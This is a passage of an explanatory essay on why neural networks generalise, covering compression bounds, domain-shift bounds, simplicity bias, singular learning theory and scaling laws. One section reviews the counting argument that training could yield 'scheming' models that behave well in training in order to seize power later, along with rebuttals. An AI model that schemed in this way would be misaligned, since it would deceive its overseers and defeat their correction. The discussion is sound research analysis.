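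Description-length bounds also differ between true and random labels. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000. A network that reproduces them all will almost certainly need a description at least that long, for which the formula gives a limit above 1. A valid limit must be high here, because the true gap is 90 points. A network trained on the true labels can have a much shorter description.

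One objection is that these bounds often apply to a modified network. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that a good bound for a simplified network does not fully explain why the original generalises. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for language models with billions of weights are not compression bounds. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), those newer bounds still rely on quantisation, which changes the model by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits.

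When a model has already been through one stage of training, a bound for a later stage can take that model as given, so the developer has to compress only the update to its weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this to bound the performance of language models after a later stage in which they earn reward for answers that can be checked automatically.

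Wilson concludes more broadly that neural networks never required a new theory of generalisation. He shows that a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, and a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the power, can behave like the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It fits data with a simple pattern mainly with low powers and makes sensible predictions between the data points, but it can also fit pure noise by using the high powers. Wilson recommends combining a very flexible class of models with a preference for simple ones. He thinks large networks do this, because they tend to end up with more compressible solutions than small ones.

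Wilson is right that the experiment with random labels left some long-standing bounds untouched, but it is less clear whether those bounds explain generalisation. A developer who compresses a trained network to 500 bytes has good evidence that the network will do well on further data of the same kind, but still doesn't know why training produced such a compressible network. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the extensive structure in real datasets. That is plausible, but it is an empirical observation and does not follow from the theorem.

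The choice of code also matters for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Wilson notes that translating between two programming languages changes the length of a description by no more than the size of a translation program, typically a few kilobytes at most, which he calls negligible beside terabytes of data. But for CIFAR-10, adding one kilobyte to a description of 1,000 bits raises the limit from 0.083 to 0.25.

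### Double descent

Classical theory led statisticians to expect a model's test error to fall as the model gets larger, then rise as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different pattern, called double descent. Test error rises as the model approaches the size at which it can first fit the training data perfectly, but beyond that size it often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Wilson traces the effect to 1989 work on simpler models.

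At the threshold, the model has just enough freedom to fit the data, so it can do so in very few ways, and noisy labels distort the fit. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and training tends to find one of the smoother ones. Belkin adds that a larger class contains every fit available to a smaller one, so its smoothest fit is at least as smooth.

This lowers the test error only if smoother fits are also more accurate, which depends on the data and on the measure of smoothness. In the curve-fitting example, the squared coefficients of the cubic h sum to 0.71, compared with 1 for the straight line f. Yet if the true relation is y = x, f is correct everywhere but h is not. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch on the handwritten digits. When they processed the images with a standard filter before fitting a linear model, the size of its weight vector rose from about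 220 to 390, while its test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### When the distribution changes

Even the newest bounds assume a fixed distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), for instance, assumes that examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. The bounds also concern average error, so a guarantee can hold while the model fails on a whole category of inputs. Suppose that 1% of the photographs in a training distribution show scenes at night, and that a classifier gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A bound might correctly guarantee its average error of 1%, but its error would be 100% if people used it only at night.

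A theorem can't guarantee anything about new settings without some assumption about how they relate to the old one. The no-free-lunch theorems show why. Suppose a model has to answer yes or no for three inputs that never occurred in training. If all eight possible sets of correct answers are equally likely, any set of predictions gets an average of 1.5 right. No learning algorithm does better than another, or even better than guessing, when we average over every possible way the world could be.

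Wilson replies that real problems are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible ones. He argues that real data tend to follow simple patterns and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which would explain why one kind of network does well on many tasks. The theorems do not contradict this, but a developer who relies on this match in a new setting is assuming that the pattern there is simple in the same way. As the example of f and g shows, data from the old setting cannot confirm that assumption.

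Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved the best-known bound for a changed distribution. For any model h in a given class,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ.

The divergence term, D, compares how often two models in the class disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the sum of old and new error for the best joint model, the single model in the class for which that sum is lowest.

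The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. If h is wrong on a new input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement on old inputs. On old inputs, the two disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors. Adding the terms gives the bound.

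Anyone with enough inputs from both settings can in principle estimate D without knowing the correct outputs, but they can't estimate λ this way. Suppose two newspapers in different cities print the same articles, each about one city or the other, and a classifier perfectly sorts them into local and non-local news for the first newspaper. The inputs are the same for both newspapers, so D = 0. But what is local to one newspaper is non-local to the other, so every label is reversed. Any model's error rates on the two newspapers then add up to 1, so λ = 1, and the classifier gets every article wrong at the second newspaper. If the second newspaper used the first one's labels instead, λ could be 0, and the classifier would be perfect there too. The unlabelled articles are the same in both cases, so no one could tell from them alone which value of λ is correct.

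Labels from the new setting would answer the question, but they would also make the theorem largely unnecessary, which is a statistical version of Steel's extrapolator's circle. With 1,000 labelled articles, Hoeffding's inequality alone limits the classifier's true error to about four percentage points above its observed error, with 95% confidence.

A developer could instead assume that λ is small, which is reasonable if the class is flexible enough to contain a model that works in both settings. But flexibility also tends to make D large. For example, the functions f and g agree at 0, 1 and 2 but disagree at 3 and 5. If the class contains both and the new inputs are 3 and 5, then D = 1 and the bound is useless. Networks that can fit random labels probably have the same problem, because a class that flexible will usually contain pairs of functions that agree on the old inputs and disagree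 on the new ones.

### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Generalisation bounds concern whether low training error leads to low test error. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this question is no longer enough for large language models, which train on so much text that both errors are already low. In their view, theorists should ask how models with the lowest possible test loss can still differ.

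Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small language model trained on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Every string has as many a's as b's, and an a never follows a b. They then gave the model openings such as abaa, where an a does follow a b, and checked whether it still balanced the number of a's and b's. Such openings have zero probability under the training distribution, so how the model completes them doesn't affect the test loss. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the model balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, while untrained models never did. They also trained two other versions of the model, adding a term to the loss that encouraged balancing in one and discouraged it in the other. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

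Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, since nothing in the loss rewarded it. This is another case of underspecification, like that of f and g.

Low test loss does not guarantee that a language model can learn in context, which means picking up a task from examples in its prompt. This holds even for prompts with nonzero probability, which matters because arguably hardly any text has exactly zero probability for a model trained on the internet. The proof uses an artificial text distribution whose ideal model can learn in context. It shows that another model can match the ideal one as closely as we like on average and still give the wrong answer to such prompts. The two models' predictions differ only on a few long prompts, which are so rare that the difference barely affects the average. The proof does not show that ordinary training would ever produce the second model.

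Finally, two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still respond differently to fine-tuning. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, that computes y = abx returns x both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. A small step of gradient descent changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second. The same fine-tuning example, with the same step size, therefore moves the second network's output about 50 times as far. No test of the networks' outputs before fine-tuning could have predicted this difference, but anyone could have calculated it from the weights.

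## Which solution training selects

Generalisation bounds do not explain why training produces a compressible network when so many others fit the same examples. One proposed explanation is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so training is likely to find a simple one. If so, one could predict what the network will do on new inputs by finding the simplest function that fits the examples.

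### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this idea on a very small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output of 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible input combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones fully describes the function the network computes, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times, without training the network, and recorded which function each draw produced.

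Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws, although even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely if all functions were equally likely. The function ranked r in frequency had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common made up about 1% of draws. If this formula also holds for the rarest functions, which are too rare to sample, probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that a standard compression method could shorten their 128-bit strings considerably. Drawing the weights from other distributions made little difference.

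Computer programs give a rough idea of why this happens. Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long and that the computer ignores any bits after the last instruction. A function that needs 100 bits of instructions leaves 900 bits free, so at least 2^900 programs compute it. If a function needs 200 bits, at least 2^800 programs compute it. A random program is therefore about 2^100 times as likely to compute the first function as the second. In a network, a simple function may similarly depend on few of the weights and leave the others free to vary.

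Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a formal version of this argument, which gives the limit

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The limit makes complex functions rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too. The limit doesn't prove that a given network is biased, so the sampling experiments were necessary.

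Even a strong bias towards simple functions in random networks might be unrelated to why trained ones generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by weakening the bias. They used networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Such networks tend to compute more complex functions when their random weights come from a wider distribution. They trained one version with a standard deviation of 1 and another with a standard deviation of 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, until neither made any mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias did significantly worse on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

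Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. That bias was still too weak because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. In the network with the stronger bias, each function of complexity K has a probability of roughly 2^(−K), which cancels this growth and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), all the functions with K = 120 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as all those with K = 20.

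Mingard and colleagues then predicted how complex the learned function would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε makes no mistakes on m training examples. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs for several targets and training set sizes. Networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were too large for the full calculation, but they also generalised worse when their initial weights came from a wider distribution.

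These experiments are good evidence that simplicity bias helps networks generalise within a distribution. The test inputs were the ones left out of training, and the bias helped only when the target was simple. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent may introduce other biases, and that these biases probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

### What counts as simple

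Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for a function, or by how sensitive its output was to changes in the input. The measures correlate but do not always agree, and it is an open question which of them best captures the regularities of the real world. The choice of measure hardly matters for separating a regular function from a random one, but it matters much more when both candidates are fairly simple, as "go right" and "go to the coin" are in CoinRun.

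The curve-fitting example shows why no measure of simplicity will do for every model. Gradient descent from zero returned the curve h when the adjustable numbers were the coefficients of 1, x, x² and x³. Suppose that we write the same family of cubics as

a + bx + cx(x−1) + dx(x−1)(x−2).

The last term is zero at all three training points, so training never moves d away from zero, and the procedure returns the straight line f. If we replace bx with b·g(x), it returns g instead. All three versions use the same data and algorithm and can express the same curves. They differ only in the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights.

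For a neural network, the architecture determines this map. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that changing the architecture can alter generalisation a great deal, whereas changing the optimiser usually has a smaller effect. He conjectures that fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, favour functions that a small circuit of logic gates could compute. Depth can also affect which rule a network learns, as can weight decay, which penalises large weights.

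The formal limit on P(f) does not identify what is special about neural networks either. A comment below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* points out that the limit also applies to fitting polynomials, which can generalise very poorly. To generalise well, a network needs a bias that is close to the limit and favours functions that are common in the world. Whether it meets the second condition depends as much on the world as on the network.

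### How more data changes the choice

A preference for simplicity competes with accuracy, and the balance between them depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, assume that a learner chooses the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

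Consider a classifier that tells water birds from land birds. Most water birds in the training photographs are in front of water, so the background is a useful shortcut. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 1,000 bits to describe, while a rule based on the bird's body takes 11,000 but saves 0.1 bits per photograph in encoding the labels. These savings make up for the extra 10,000 bits after 100,000 photographs. Until then, a learner that minimises total description length would rely on the background and would misclassify ducks photographed on grass.

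More data can also make a model transfer less well. Subtle cues in each photograph might reveal where it was taken, and a still more complicated rule could use them to improve predictions for those places. With enough photographs, the learner would switch to this rule, which may fail on photographs from new places. Marty and colleagues therefore expect that in some cases a model will transfer well only if it is trained on an intermediate amount of data.

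They tested this on the task of classifying handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue. A small watermark carried information about the environment the image came from, and the researchers could make this information harder to exploit by increasing the number of watermark patterns. They report that the networks' choice of features changed along the same path as an ideal compressor's. This is one of the more direct attempts to use a theory of simplicity to predict behaviour after a shift. But the researchers had built the dataset and knew which cues it contained, whereas someone with a large collection of real photographs would have to discover the cues first.

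If two rules agree on every training example, D is the same for both, and more data of the same kind never changes which rule training selects. "Go right" and "get the coin" agreed on the ordinary CoinRun levels, which may be why training on a huge number of those levels did not help but including a small share of altered ones did. The formula doesn't strictly apply to these agents, because they learned from reward instead of labels.

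### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, describes a similar competition in terms of a network's weights. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to deep learning, explains the name in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024). In a singular model, such as a neural network, different parameters can give the same model, whereas classical statistics assumes they never do. For example, in the network y = abx, different pairs of weights a and b give the same function if they have the same product.

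Most results in the theory concern Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over all settings of the weights. It then raises the probability of settings that predicted the data well and lowers the others. The result is called the posterior. After n examples with average loss ℓ_n(w), the posterior probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to

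Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−nℓ_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

A region can therefore have a high probability because its settings have low loss or because it contains many settings whose loss is nearly as low. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the approximation for large n around a solution u:

−log Z_n(U) ≈ nℓ_n(u) + λ(u) log n.

A region is more probable when this quantity is smaller. The first term is the total loss. In the second, λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly good settings become scarce as the allowed loss falls. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its best setting is w = 0. If the loss rises as w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum span a range proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ = 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor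 of 10.

The logarithm appears because, after n examples, weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n keep almost none of their probability. The remaining settings make up about n^(−λ) of the region, and the negative logarithm of that share is λ log n. In a classical model with d weights, λ is d/2. Redundant weights make it lower.

Suppose that a complex solution has a loss lower than a simple one by 0.001 but a λ higher by 10. The posterior gives more weight to the simple solution as long as 10 ln n is greater than 0.001n, which holds up to about 117,000 examples. The change is abrupt. If we ignore the smaller terms in the approximation, the odds are more than 400 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 110,000 examples and about 2,000 to 1 against it at 125,000.

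| Examples | Total loss saved by the complex solution | Its extra complexity cost | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 108 | simple |
| 110,000 | 110 | 116 | simple |
| 125,000 | 125 | 117 | complex |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | complex |

A Bayesian learner can prefer a simple solution to a complex one even when the simple one is measurably worse on the training distribution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where developers intended the complex solution and the simple one only resembles it.

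If the two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable by a factor that grows with n. This doesn't solve the problem of underspecification, because λ depends on the loss over the training distribution and not on what a solution does elsewhere. In the original cubic model, f, g and h all lie on a straight line of perfect fits in the space of coefficients, and λ is 3/2 at every point on that line. The approximation above therefore can't distinguish between them, and the choice depends on the prior.

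Liam Carroll and colleagues looked for the tradeoff between loss and complexity in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), each prompt contained inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. The training prompts used a fixed set of rules. When this set was of intermediate size, the models first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that works for linear rules in general. They later specialised in the training rules, which lowered their training loss but made them worse on new rules. Estimates of the local learning coefficient supported the researchers' explanation that the models had replaced a simpler solution with a more accurate but more complex one.

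Carroll and colleagues' models thus moved from a solution that transferred well to one that didn't. Marty and colleagues expect that this can happen with too much data. A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen steady improvement. But the formula contains the number of examples, whereas the change happened over the course of training. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that gradient descent at a given step tends towards the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour after some number of examples, and that this number rises as training continues. Without a known conversion from steps to examples, the formula can't be used to predict when the change will come.

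### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse objects that none of this explains why neural networks generalise, because a function with a low λ need not be simple. His example is a redundant way of writing polynomials of degree four with 15 weights, in which he thinks x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler curves. Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower λ, but agreed that someone could construct a model with the property Skalse described.

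A model with a single weight u is enough to show it:

y = [1 + u²(1 − u)]x + (1 − u)x(x−1)(x−2).

The model computes f when u = 1 and g when u = 0. At the training points 0, 1 and 2, the last term vanishes and the error is u²(1 − u)x. The squared error therefore rises as u⁴ near g, where λ = 1/4, and as (u − 1)² near f, where λ = 1/2. After 10,000 examples, the posterior favours g over f by a factor of about 10, ignoring a constant factor. A wider range of u gives a small error near g than near f, so the posterior favours g even though hardly anyone would call it the simpler function.

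Skalse concludes that the theory must also assume that regions of low λ contain simple functions, which he thinks is probably true of neural networks. But he argues that if we assume a strong bias towards simple functions, and that training resembles random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data, we can explain generalisation without λ. He also objects that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why models generalise.

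In his reply, Murfet separates two puzzles. The first is how models with far more weights than they seem to need can generalise at all, and he thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He agrees that the theory is far from solving that, and accepts that some introductions to it had given readers the wrong impression. He thinks the theory is currently most useful for explaining phase transitions, in which a network's internal structure changes suddenly during training. Skalse also expects it to be useful for this.

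Patrick Forré, of the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the parameter-function map. The value of λ depends on that map, and Watanabe proved that the expected error of a Bayesian learner is approximately λ/n for large n. With λ = 500 and a million examples, the average loss would be about 0.0005 higher than that of perfect predictions. This result applies only to the training distribution. A weaker form of Skalse's objection still holds, because the theorem is true for any suitable map. Someone who wants to know which functions a given network favours therefore has to calculate or measure λ for that network.

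According to a comment in the thread *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, the coefficient does not depend on the prior under very weak conditions. This makes it easier to predict in-distribution error without knowing the prior, but is much less helpful for choosing between f, g and h, because that choice depends on the prior.

Researchers also disagree about how far results on Bayesian learning carry over to gradient descent. Skalse regards the two as similar in practice. He co-authored an earlier comparison, on which Mingard and colleagues rely, which found that training runs reached each function roughly as often as random sampling would, across many datasets and architectures. Murfet thinks the gap is larger. Another participant in the discussion noted that networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can find a solution that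 generalises but sometimes memorise the examples instead. He thought this made sense only if gradient descent and Bayesian sampling are quite different.

Agreement to a first approximation is enough to explain why the typical network has a low test error. It is much less useful for predicting one unusual behaviour, because two procedures can match in overall accuracy and still differ in how often they produce a particular rare function.

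### A bound that allows the distribution to change

Singular learning theory normally assumes that examples come independently from one distribution. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound without that assumption, so the inputs may arrive in any order and from any source. One fixed program generates a yes-or-no label for each input, possibly at random, and a Bayesian learner predicts each label in turn. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a finite region of weight space and updates after seeing each label. Its error on an example is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

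Choose any setting of the weights w* as a reference and any tolerance ε. Then, over n examples,

total error of the learner ≤ total error of w* + nε + C.

C is the number of bits needed to specify w* to within the tolerance ε. Suppose the settings whose predictions stay within ε of w*'s on every possible input fill a thousandth of the prior's volume. Then C is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

The proof is short. Because the learner updates by Bayes' rule, the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive labels equals the probability that a setting gives to the whole sequence, averaged over the prior. This average is at least the contribution from settings close to w*, which make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior and each give the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives it. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C−nε) times the probability under w*, and taking logarithms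 gives the bound. The proof does not depend on how the inputs were chosen.

The volume in C plays the same role as the volume behind λ, but it is harder to make large because a parameter setting has to match w* on every input that might occur, rather than match the data on average over the training distribution. Bushnaq notes that leaving out inputs the model will never see, such as images above a certain brightness, can tighten the bound. He does not know how much smaller the volume is in practice when a solution must also work outside the training distribution.

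The bound limits the total error, but the errors can still occur just after a shift. For example, suppose a learner considers only f and g, gives each a probability of one half, and has to predict whether y is greater than 5. Both functions give the answer no on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, so even a million training examples from these inputs leave the probabilities unchanged. At x = 3 only g gives the answer yes, so the learner gives each answer a probability of one half and loses one bit, which is the entire loss that the bound allows (log₂ 2 = 1).

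A stronger bias can make this worse. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.999 for f and the correct function is g, its loss on that input is about 10 bits, because it confidently predicts the wrong label. This loss is also within the bound, since g has a prior probability of only 0.001. For a large network, C could be thousands or millions of bits, which would allow a long run of confident mistakes.

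After its mistake at x = 3, the learner in this example sees the correct label and never makes that error again. Developers, however, usually freeze a network's weights before people use it. A learner that stopped updating before the shift would lose the same 10 bits every time x = 3 appeared, and the bound would no longer limit its total loss.

The choice of w* also implicitly assumes that some weights predict well both before and after the shift, and the bound is only useful if such weights exist. Ben-David and colleagues likewise needed their best joint model to predict well in both settings. In the example of the two newspapers, no weights can do this unless the input shows which newspaper the article is for.

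### Deep learning as program synthesis

Bushnaq's proof follows an older result about learners that consider all computer programs of a given length. The resemblance fits a view of deep learning as program synthesis, an automated search for a program that meets a specification. The training examples are the specification, and the trained weights are the program. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who hold a version of this view, argue that much of the structure in the world is algorithmic and that networks predict well by learning to reproduce it. They expect the learned programs to look more like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb than like clean code.

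If the view were exactly right, program length would supply the missing measure of simplicity. Bushnaq says that proving the view would require showing that a learner that searches over programs does almost as well as one that searches over networks, and vice versa. He thinks something like the first claim is true, because a computer can simulate a network. He thinks the second is generally false, because polynomials also satisfy his definition of a network and he doubts that a random polynomial behaves much like a random program. The second claim may hold for architectures that can simulate a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he tried and failed to prove this.

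Even a proof would hold only up to a constant, which is the length added by building a simulated computer out of weights. That constant could easily exceed the difference in length between two short rules such as "go right" and "go to the coin".

### The counting argument for scheming

Some researchers have reasoned from inductive bias to predict how very capable AI systems will turn out. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls a model "scheming" if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A scheming model and one with the intended goal could behave identically throughout training, so the choice between them is underspecified.

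According to the counting argument, training is likely to produce the schemer. Evan Hubinger gave a version of this argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Only a narrow range of goals would make a model do what its developers want for its own sake. But a model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, if it understood that its developers would otherwise change it. There are therefore many more schemers than models with the intended goal, and nothing obvious in training distinguishes them.

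Carlsmith distinguishes a strict form of the argument, which converts the number of possible schemers into a probability, from a hazy form, which he finds more persuasive. In the hazy form, a model seems to have many ways to end up scheming while still doing well in training, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is a reason to rule it out.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually succeed. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 2^64 functions that fit the training data gets all the other inputs right. A learner that treated all of these functions as equally likely did no better than guessing, while the real networks did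 much better on simple targets. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that one could replace without changing the rest of the network.

Hubinger answered that their parody should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more of these than complex ones do, so the count correctly predicts that networks generalise. He had meant his own argument to count this way, which builds in a preference for simplicity.

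This reply preserves counting as a method, but it greatly weakens the argument from the number of possible goals. Suppose a schemer could have any of a million goals, and specifying one of them takes 20 extra bits. A million is about 2^20, and each goal has a weight of 2^(−20), so together they count for about as much as a single goal that needed no extra bits. Mingard and colleagues found the same cancellation between the number of functions and their probability. The comparison then depends on how many bits it takes to specify each kind of model. A schemer needs some goal and the ability to reason about its own training, while the intended model needs an accurate representation of what its developers want. Hubinger argues that the schemer could take fewer bits because its goal can be very simple. That is possible, but no one has measured either number, and the cubic models show that the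 answer could depend on the architecture.

Small differences in loss could matter as much. If a schemer's extra reasoning raised its average loss by one part in a million, the intended model would gain an advantage of 1,000 in the log odds after a billion examples. The schemer's λ would have to be lower by about 48 to offset this. Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network, but they cannot calculate it for a kind of model that no one has built. The comparison also leaves out the order in which a network's goals and understanding develop during training. If a network acquires something close to the intended goal before it understands that it is in training, gradient descent may stay near that solution even if schemers occupy more of the weight space.

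## Theories that predict averages and special cases

Nobody can calculate a description length or a local learning coefficient for a network that does not exist yet. Some theorists therefore study quantities they can predict before training, such as a large network's average loss. Others predict how a network will respond to particular new inputs, but only for simple architectures or tasks.

### Learning mechanics

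*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that several lines of research are converging on a theory of deep learning called learning mechanics. The paper sets seven goals for this theory. It should start from first principles, make quantitative claims and pass experimental tests. It should cover the training process, internal representations and final weights together, yet stay simple enough to give insight. It should also help engineers and be explicit about where it breaks down.

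They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible. One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as the two-weight network y = abx when the correct relation is y = sx. If a and b start equal and tiny, and training takes very small steps, the product ab at first grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so a relation twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Larger networks of this kind learn the strongest pattern in the data first, and ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

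Theorists can also simplify a network by treating it as infinitely large. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and the law still describes a real container of gas.

Some measurements follow simple laws even where no one can solve the equations. One is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. If the loss in that direction is sw²/2, where s is the sharpness and w is the displacement from the minimum, a step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηs. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. When researchers train typical networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η and then stays close to it.

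The other two kinds of evidence concern the settings that developers choose and similarities between networks. Theory can sometimes specify how one setting, such as the learning rate, should change when another does. Networks with different architectures also often end up behaving alike. For instance, several types of image generator produced nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point.

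Simon and colleagues mostly want to predict aggregates, because averages over many weights or examples tend to follow laws, while individual weights do not. They also prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. This is a sensible way to study training, but it can miss very rare behaviour, such as a dangerous response to one request in 100,000.

### Choosing a learning rate for a large network

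The clearest practical success of this research is a method for setting the learning rate. Training fails if the rate is too high and wastes time if it is too low. Trying several values on a very large network is expensive, so developers would rather find the best value on a small network and reuse it. This doesn't work with the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, meaning that its layers contain more units.

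A single unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training the weights are random, so the products partly cancel, and their sum is only about √n times as large as a typical product. Scaling the initial weights by 1/√n therefore keeps the sum about the same size at every width.

The changes made by training add up instead of cancelling. If a larger sum would lower the loss, every weight moves in the direction that makes the sum larger. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly η whatever the size of its slope, so one step changes the sum by about nη. In a network 16 times as wide, the same learning rate would produce a change 16 times as large. To keep the change constant, the learning rate for these weights has to be proportional to 1/n. If a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096.

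The last layer needs separate treatment because scaling its output by 1/√n lets a very wide network fit the data while its internal weights barely move. Its features then stay as they were at the random start, and training amounts to linear regression on them. Scaling the output by 1/n instead makes the weights move further, so the network develops new features. The Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, combines the scalings that let features change at any width without making the outputs explode. Developers then only have to tune the constant in front of the width factor. Simon and colleagues reproduce a result by Greg Yang and others in which the best value of this constant stayed nearly the same for transformers of different widths.

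The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues accept that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. The method also does not predict which solution a network finds, which can depend on the scaling and the learning rate. A developer therefore could not use it to predict whether an agent would learn to go right or to go to the coin.

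### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are more directly about performance. A typical one has the form

L = E + A × D^(−α),

where L is the loss after training, D is the amount of training data, and E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. If α = 0.1, ten times as much data removes about 21% of the loss above E. Similar laws hold for the size of the network and the computing power. Simon and colleagues say that no one yet knows why the loss follows a power law, or can reliably calculate α from the properties of the data and the architecture. Developers have to measure it.

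The fitted law can forecast larger runs because the small runs varied in model size and amount of data. But every loss in the fit was an average over the same distribution, and the formula has no variable for the kind of input, so it gives no reason to expect the same constants to hold on another distribution.

Like a generalisation bound, it can also hide a failure within the original distribution. Suppose again that 1% of the photographs show scenes at night. A larger training run reduces the loss on daytime photographs from 2 to 1 but raises the loss on night photographs from 2 to 3. The average falls from 2 to 1.02, close to the 1.00 expected if both had halved.

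A developer who has labelled night photographs can fit a separate law to them and extrapolate it as well. This solves the problem only for kinds of input that the developer has anticipated and can collect.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of a wide range of image classifiers before and after various distribution shifts. The new test sets included new photographs of familiar objects, satellite images from later years and animals photographed by cameras in new places. For many of these shifts, when accuracy after the shift was plotted against accuracy before it, the models fell close to a single straight line, even though they differed in architecture, training method and amount of training data.

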